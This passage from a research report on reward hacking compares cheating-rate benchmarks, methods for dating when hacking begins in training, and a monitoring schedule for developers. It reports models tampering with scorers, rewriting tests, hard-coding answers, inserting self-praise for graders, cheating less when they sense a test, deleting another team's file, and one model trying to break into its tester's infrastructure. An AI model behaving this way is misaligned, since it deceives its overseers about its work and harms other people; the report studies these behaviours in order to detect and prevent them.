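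A rate also doesn't reflect how serious each case is. A configuration mistake made one AISI test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In a table of rates, it would count the same as looking up a solution online.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a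 shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are 8 of the 20 models:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

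The GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 figures are on Gray Swan's own page, and the other four appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top of the table mean much less. If each scenario had one variant, a single cheating run would add 0.8 points to the score. Some scenarios presumably have more than one, since 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, but the lowest scores probably depend on a handful of runs. The average also doesn't show how cheating is spread across the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario.

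### Why the rates aren't comparable

Ranking the AISI and Gray Swan figures together would be a mistake. AISI's tasks require the model to attack systems, which gives it many chances to attack the wrong one, while Gray Swan's are ordinary tasks in which a model is less likely to cross a boundary by misunderstanding. AISI counts attempts over all runs of its cyber tasks, while Gray Swan averages over scenarios. They also tested different generations of models and define cheating differently.

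AISI's monitor flagged GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs, but the model's hacking rate in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* was only 8.5%, even though that figure counts three games in a row as one attempt. A model's rate of cheating depends on its tasks, instructions and opportunities, so neither number is a general rate for GPT-5.4.

A developer can use the rate of flagged transcripts to compare its own checkpoints if the tasks, prompts, detector and threshold stay fixed. If it improves the detector halfway through a run, it should rescore the earlier transcripts with the new version.

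### What a low rate leaves open

A policy may rarely cheat in a test because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra lists this awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. OpenAI also ran a simulation using over 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model. Tasks from real work are probably harder to distinguish from deployment, but the number of flags still depends on what the monitor can detect.

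A low cheating rate also doesn't tell us what the policy is trying to achieve. A policy that aims to help its users and a policy that aims for a high score will behave the same way whenever honest work is the best way to score. Their behavior differs only when the grader rewards something other than what users want, and even then the transcript may contain nothing that looks like cheating. For example, a detector of forbidden actions won't flag a policy that writes long answers because it expects the grader to score them higher.

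In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested directly for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward more often than earlier versions did, so in this run, reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to seek reward.

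This evidence comes from one model without safety training, so it doesn't establish that released models with low cheating rates are seeking reward. But it means cheating and reward seeking have to be measured separately. A policy could learn that cheating gets caught, and so cheat less, while becoming more focused on its score. Its cheating rate would then be a poor guide to what it would do under a weaker grader.

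## Dating the start of reward hacking and the part exploration plays

A cheating rate describes the policy at one checkpoint. To decide which checkpoint to keep, a developer also has to know the *onset* of hacking, the point in training when it began to spread. The onset depends partly on exploration, because training can reinforce a hack only after a rollout has used it.

### A policy has to find a flaw before it can exploit it

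Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a low-compute test of how exploration affects when reward hacking starts. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. It repeated the run with words that the untrained model used more or less often.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
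|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

With 128 rollouts per step, a word that has a 0.16% chance of appearing in each rollout turns up in about one step in five, so the policy has few early chances to learn that the word is rewarded. The three lowest rates come from one, two and three stories out of 640, so their exact order is uncertain.

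Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The results support this for a hack that appears once in several hundred rollouts. But a 100-step run samples only 12,800 rollouts, so a hack with a one-in-a-million probability per rollout would have about a 1% chance of appearing during the run.

*Countdown-Code* provides causal evidence that exposure to cheating before reinforcement learning affects later hacking. When the team trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The team then gave three small models 2,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning, and varied the share that contained cheating while keeping the total fixed. Hacking began later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. Exposure isn't always sufficient, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after learning from examples that included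 some cheating.

When reward hacking starts also depends on what else the policy can learn. In another experiment, Prime Intellect kept the writing task and the hidden word the same but changed how it scored the task. The word appeared in half of the answers by step 38 when an answer had to pass every check, which the model almost never managed. This took 47 and 51 steps under two rules that the model already satisfied perfectly, and 58 and 77 steps under two rules that let the model improve gradually.

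GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce this pattern, since it magnifies even a tiny bonus when every rollout in a group gets the same score for the real task. If the task scores vary, the bonus is only one source of the differences in reward. Prime Intellect reports one figure per condition, so the smaller differences between conditions may be due to chance.

### CHERRL

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a grader's biases or the true quality of every answer, so there is no correct onset against which to test a detector. The researchers behind *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* get around this by adding a bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses one grader to mark each answer against the rubric and another to look for a chosen feature. The training score is

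$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The team tested four biases: *lexical* (particular words), *tone* (blessings and reassuring closings), *self-praise* (claims about the answer's own quality) and *format* (a fixed three-part structure). They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, which made eight runs.

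The "clean" score lacks the added bias, but the grader may have other biases. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team tracks two quantities at each step $t$. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the two scores over the $N_t$ answers sampled at that step:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(t,i) - J_{\text{clean}}(t,i)\big)$$

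The *shortcut prevalence* is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut:

$$M(t) = 100\cdot\frac{1}{|H_t|}\sum_{i\in H_t} c(i)$$

Here $H_t$ is the set of answers with a training score of at least 0.99, and $c(i)$ is 1 if a fixed text-matching rule finds the shortcut in answer $i$. The team averages each quantity over five neighbouring steps to reduce the effect of any single unusual batch. For example, gaps of 0.05, 0.16, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 give 0.09 for the middle step.

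Onset is the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds. Because any one pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, the team combines each of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The *reference onset* is the most common of the 12 resulting steps, or the earliest of them if there is a tie. The earliest and latest of the 12 steps form an interval around it.

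Suppose the smoothed values are as follows:

| Step | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Shortcut prevalence | 13% | 16% | 19% | 22% | 26% | 28% | 33% |

With thresholds of 0.10 and 20%, prevalence reaches its threshold at step 103 and the gap reaches its threshold at step 104, so the onset is step 104. The 12 pairs of thresholds give step 104 four times, steps 105 and 106 three times each, and steps 102 and 103 once each. The reference onset is therefore step 104, with an interval from 102 to 106.

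Subtracting the clean score from the reward leaves only the bonus, so the reward gap $G(t)$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earned it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers had the feature, whether the clean score rose or fell, so the gap doesn't measure lost quality. Prevalence counts the same shortcut among top-scoring answers, where it is overrepresented because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify. The rule therefore dates the spread of the shortcut, and the clean score is needed to tell whether the answers got worse.

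### When hacking began in CHERRL

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, and in those runs the clean score then fell or levelled off while the training score kept rising.

| Prompts | Bias | Reference onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
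| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

No hacking appeared with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. The CHERRL team suspects that the policy needed longer to find these features because they are rare in answers to those prompts, but the team didn't extend the runs to check.

Reward hacking that starts late can still do substantial damage. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1, the worst result among the three biases the model exploited there.

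The last column of the table is the team's explanation for the dates. The *odds ratio* compares how common the shortcut is in successful and unsuccessful answers:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{s\,(1-u)}{u\,(1-s)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of successful answers that contain the shortcut, and $u$ is the share of unsuccessful ones that do. An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. The team calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. If 4% of successful answers and 8% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.48. When the ratio is below 1, training on the real task tends to make self-praise rarer, which should delay its discovery. If the ratio were above 1, the same training would make the shortcut more common along with good answers.

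Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With so few runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Both runs with low ratios and late onsets involve self-praise, so some other property of that bias could explain the late onsets.

The team's follow-up weakens the case further. They repeated two of the runs, lexical bias on HealthBench and format bias on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, the format bias had the higher odds ratio but a much later onset, the reverse of the proposed relation. The odds ratio could plausibly influence when a policy finds a flaw, but the evidence doesn't justify using it to predict when that will happen.

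The same follow-up shows how much the measured start of reward hacking can depend on the rule used to date it. For the format bias, prevalence reached 30% at step 311 or 312 regardless of the bonus size. But the reference onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262 as the bonus grew, probably because a larger bonus turns the same prevalence into a larger reward gap.

The team calls the ease of finding a flaw its *discoverability* and the speed at which the policy then amplifies it its *exploitability*. In five of the six runs, all but the one with the format bias, prevalence rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. When the team directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 66% of trials for format and 95% to 100% for the other biases. A shortcut that is hard to write may therefore spread slowly, but the evidence for this is a single slow case.

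### Finding the onset from the training log

The team also built an agent that looks for when reward hacking starts without access to the clean score. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores from each step, and can run its own analyses. In successful searches, it compared early and late answers, guessed the shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared at intermediate steps, and narrowed the range of steps where hacking could have started.

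Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent gave estimates that were 4, 5, 6, 7, 16 and 82 steps from the reference onsets. The largest error was for the format bias, though the estimate of step 383 still fell within the wide interval. The agent's errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents given the same logs. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps, detected no hacking in three of the six runs. The agent costs about five cents per run.

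These results come from complete logs, in which the agent could see the finished hack and work backwards. A live detector would have less evidence. The test also left out the two runs without hacking, so it can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate. The agent sometimes found the right date for the wrong reason. On a self-praise run, a version with a different underlying model dated the start of the hack to within one step but described the hack as a formatting template.

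### Predicting onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run begins, when reward hacking will start. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode programming problems in two environments, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, the prompt mentions a test function without showing it, and the policy can earn full reward by writing its own easy version. In the other, the policy can earn full reward by hard-coding the example answers.

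SimHack defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* instead counts a policy as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, or once correctness falls below half the starting model's rate. If 30% of rollouts are hacks and 28% are correct, hacking has begun under this definition but not under SimHack's.

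The simulator doesn't run a language model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, starting from the untrained policy's actual rates. At each simulated step, it:

1. selects prompts in the planned order;
2. draws the planned number of rollouts from their probabilities;
3. updates the probabilities for every prompt.

In simplified form, the update is

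$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities and $B_t$ the sampled results, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and $\beta$ adds new tendencies, including ones that spread from other prompts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fit both to real runs, then repeat the simulation many times to get a range of onsets.

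They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted onset for the larger one under eight training set-ups. The median error averaged 11.3% across the set-ups, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much onset varies between repeats. Both methods had zero error in one set-up, probably because no run reached onset and all received the same maximum value. Without that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

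The simulator needs example runs with the same prompts and a working detector for the hack. Developers can therefore use it to plan around a known flaw, but not to discover an unknown one.

### More rollouts and easier problems first

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 can make reward hacking start earlier. In a step with 16 prompts, a hack with a 0.1% probability per rollout has a 23% chance of appearing at least once with 16 rollouts per prompt, and a 64% chance with 64. More rollouts also make rare correct solutions easier to find, so extra exploration has both benefits and risks.

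However, reward hacking that starts at an earlier step may not start after fewer rollouts. With 16 prompts per step, if onset moved from step 120 to step 80 when the number of rollouts per prompt rose from 16 to 64, the policy would have produced 30,720 rollouts before onset in the first case and 81,920 in the second.

Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other problem orders. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hack. This fits Prime Intellect's finding that the hidden word spread fastest when the real task was nearly impossible.

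They used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, then tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Reordering the problems did not remove the flaw that allowed the hacking.

The policy's initial hacking rate did not reliably predict when onset would occur. One policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. Prime Intellect found a clearer relation because it changed only the rewarded word and kept the model and training settings fixed.

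### What variety does around onset

There is little direct evidence on how varied a model's outputs are when reward hacking starts. Neither CHERRL nor SimHack reports entropy or diversity around the onset dates it establishes, so the evidence below comes from a few runs and from comparisons of finished models.

Prime Intellect measured how much the hidden reward varied within groups. This variance was near zero at first, peaked within two steps of the point at which half the answers contained the rewarded word, and then collapsed. This pattern is almost inevitable, because the variance of a yes-or-no quantity with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half. Measuring the variance also requires knowing the hack, and it doesn't capture changes in the rest of the text. In the forest stories, rewarding "Tuesday" also made "iron" 20 percentage points more common and "crystal" less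 common, so the policy was changing the stories as well as adding the word.

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a slide-making agent with 7 billion parameters to use 14 tools. One tool, which reviewed the slides, always reported success, and calling it earned a small bonus. At step 200, the agent completed 95.8% of its tasks. By step 300 it completed none, and by step 1,000 it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides.

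The average training reward rose throughout. Rewards still varied widely at step 300, which the researchers first took for healthy diversity but later concluded was left over from the original model's behaviour. In this run, the spread of rewards did not clearly narrow until after the hack had ruined the agent's work.

Evidence from finished models is harder to interpret:

- *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) treats repeated phrases as a sign of hacking. Its repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after ordinary rubric training and was 7.52 with the paper's own method. But models trained on their own judgements also inserted stray foreign characters into stories, a hack that would tend to lower repetition.
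- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used a reward based on token entropy. With 16 rollouts per prompt, accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and fell to 13.9%, while answers grew to about 8,100 tokens and entropy over whole rollouts approached zero. With 8 or 12 rollouts, the answers shrank to under 1,400 tokens instead. Since the reward depended on entropy, its fall isn't independent evidence of how other hacks behave.
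- *Countdown-Code* suggests that one model had collapsed around a single hack, because it cheated 96.3% of the time without random sampling and 85.0% with it. A fully collapsed policy should be less sensitive to randomness, so this is weak support. The finding that nearly all its hacks rewrote the test is stronger.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work by Miao and colleagues in which the size of the activations in the model's last layer dropped sharply as hacking occurred. The survey connects this drop to a policy that ignores the prompt and writes whatever template scores well, which may be related to template collapse. Logging the activation size would take little compute, but it would miss hacks that respond to the prompt, such as hard-coding each problem's expected answers.

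Successful training also reduces variety, so a fall in variety isn't enough to identify hacking. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that diversity fell steadily during reinforcement learning as the policy grew more confident in high-reward answers. If 15 of 16 rollouts use one approach and the other uses a second, the effective number of approaches is 1.26, whether the 15 solve the problem or rewrite the test.

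Variety can even rise while a hack spreads. Suppose a policy always uses one honest method, so its effective number of approaches is one. That number rises to two when half the rollouts use a single hack instead, then falls back to one when all of them do. The rise would look like improved exploration on a diversity chart.

### A monitoring schedule

At every step, the developer can log the average and spread of rewards, the share of groups with identical scores, answer length, token entropy and the results of any checks for known hacks. Saving all the rollouts is also worthwhile. In CHERRL's lexical run on HealthBench, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so the whole rise could fall between two checkpoints.

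Every 20 to 50 steps, the developer should run an independent check on a fixed set of prompts, using hidden tests or a reference grader. At the same checkpoint, they should measure variety among valid rollouts, test whether the reasoning depends on the prompt, and read a random sample along with some of the highest-scoring answers. The two kinds of measurement can then be read together:

| Training score | Independent score | Variety | Likely explanation | Next step |
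|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady or rising | Useful learning | Continue |
| Rising | Rising | Falling | The policy is settling on solutions that work | Continue, but check pass@k on unsolved problems |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Steady or rising | A hack may be spreading beside honest work | Pause and read new high-scoring answers |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Falling | A hack may have taken over | Stop, find the onset and repair the reward |
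| Flat | Flat | Falling | Exploration has collapsed without a visible hack | Change the problems or sampling, or control entropy |

*What Broke & Why* recommends a similar joint rule. Low entropy alone triggers a warning and a saved checkpoint, and the run stops only if rewards also vary little and the held-out score has stopped improving. This avoids stopping a run whose policy is successfully narrowing, but it is too lenient for hacking, because entropy and reward spread may stay high while hacking increases. In one of the book's runs, a search agent's training score was about 0.50 at step 1,000, around 300 steps before the obvious collapse, but its held-out accuracy had already fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. A training score that rises while the independent score falls over two or three checkpoints should be enough to pause the run.

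Once the developer has identified the shortcut in late answers, they can date its onset by writing a search for it, choosing a threshold such as 20% of high-scoring rollouts, and measuring prevalence halfway through the run. They then repeat the measurement halfway through the later half if prevalence was below the threshold, or the earlier half if it wasn't, and keep halving in this way. For a run with 24 checkpoints, five measurements are enough to find the first one above the threshold, provided prevalence rose fairly steadily. The saved rollouts between that checkpoint and the previous one give the exact step.

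Once the developer has fixed the flaw, training can restart from a checkpoint from before reward hacking began. The shortcut should be no more common in that checkpoint than in the starting model, because if the fix is incomplete, even a low rate of the shortcut lets the policy relearn it faster.
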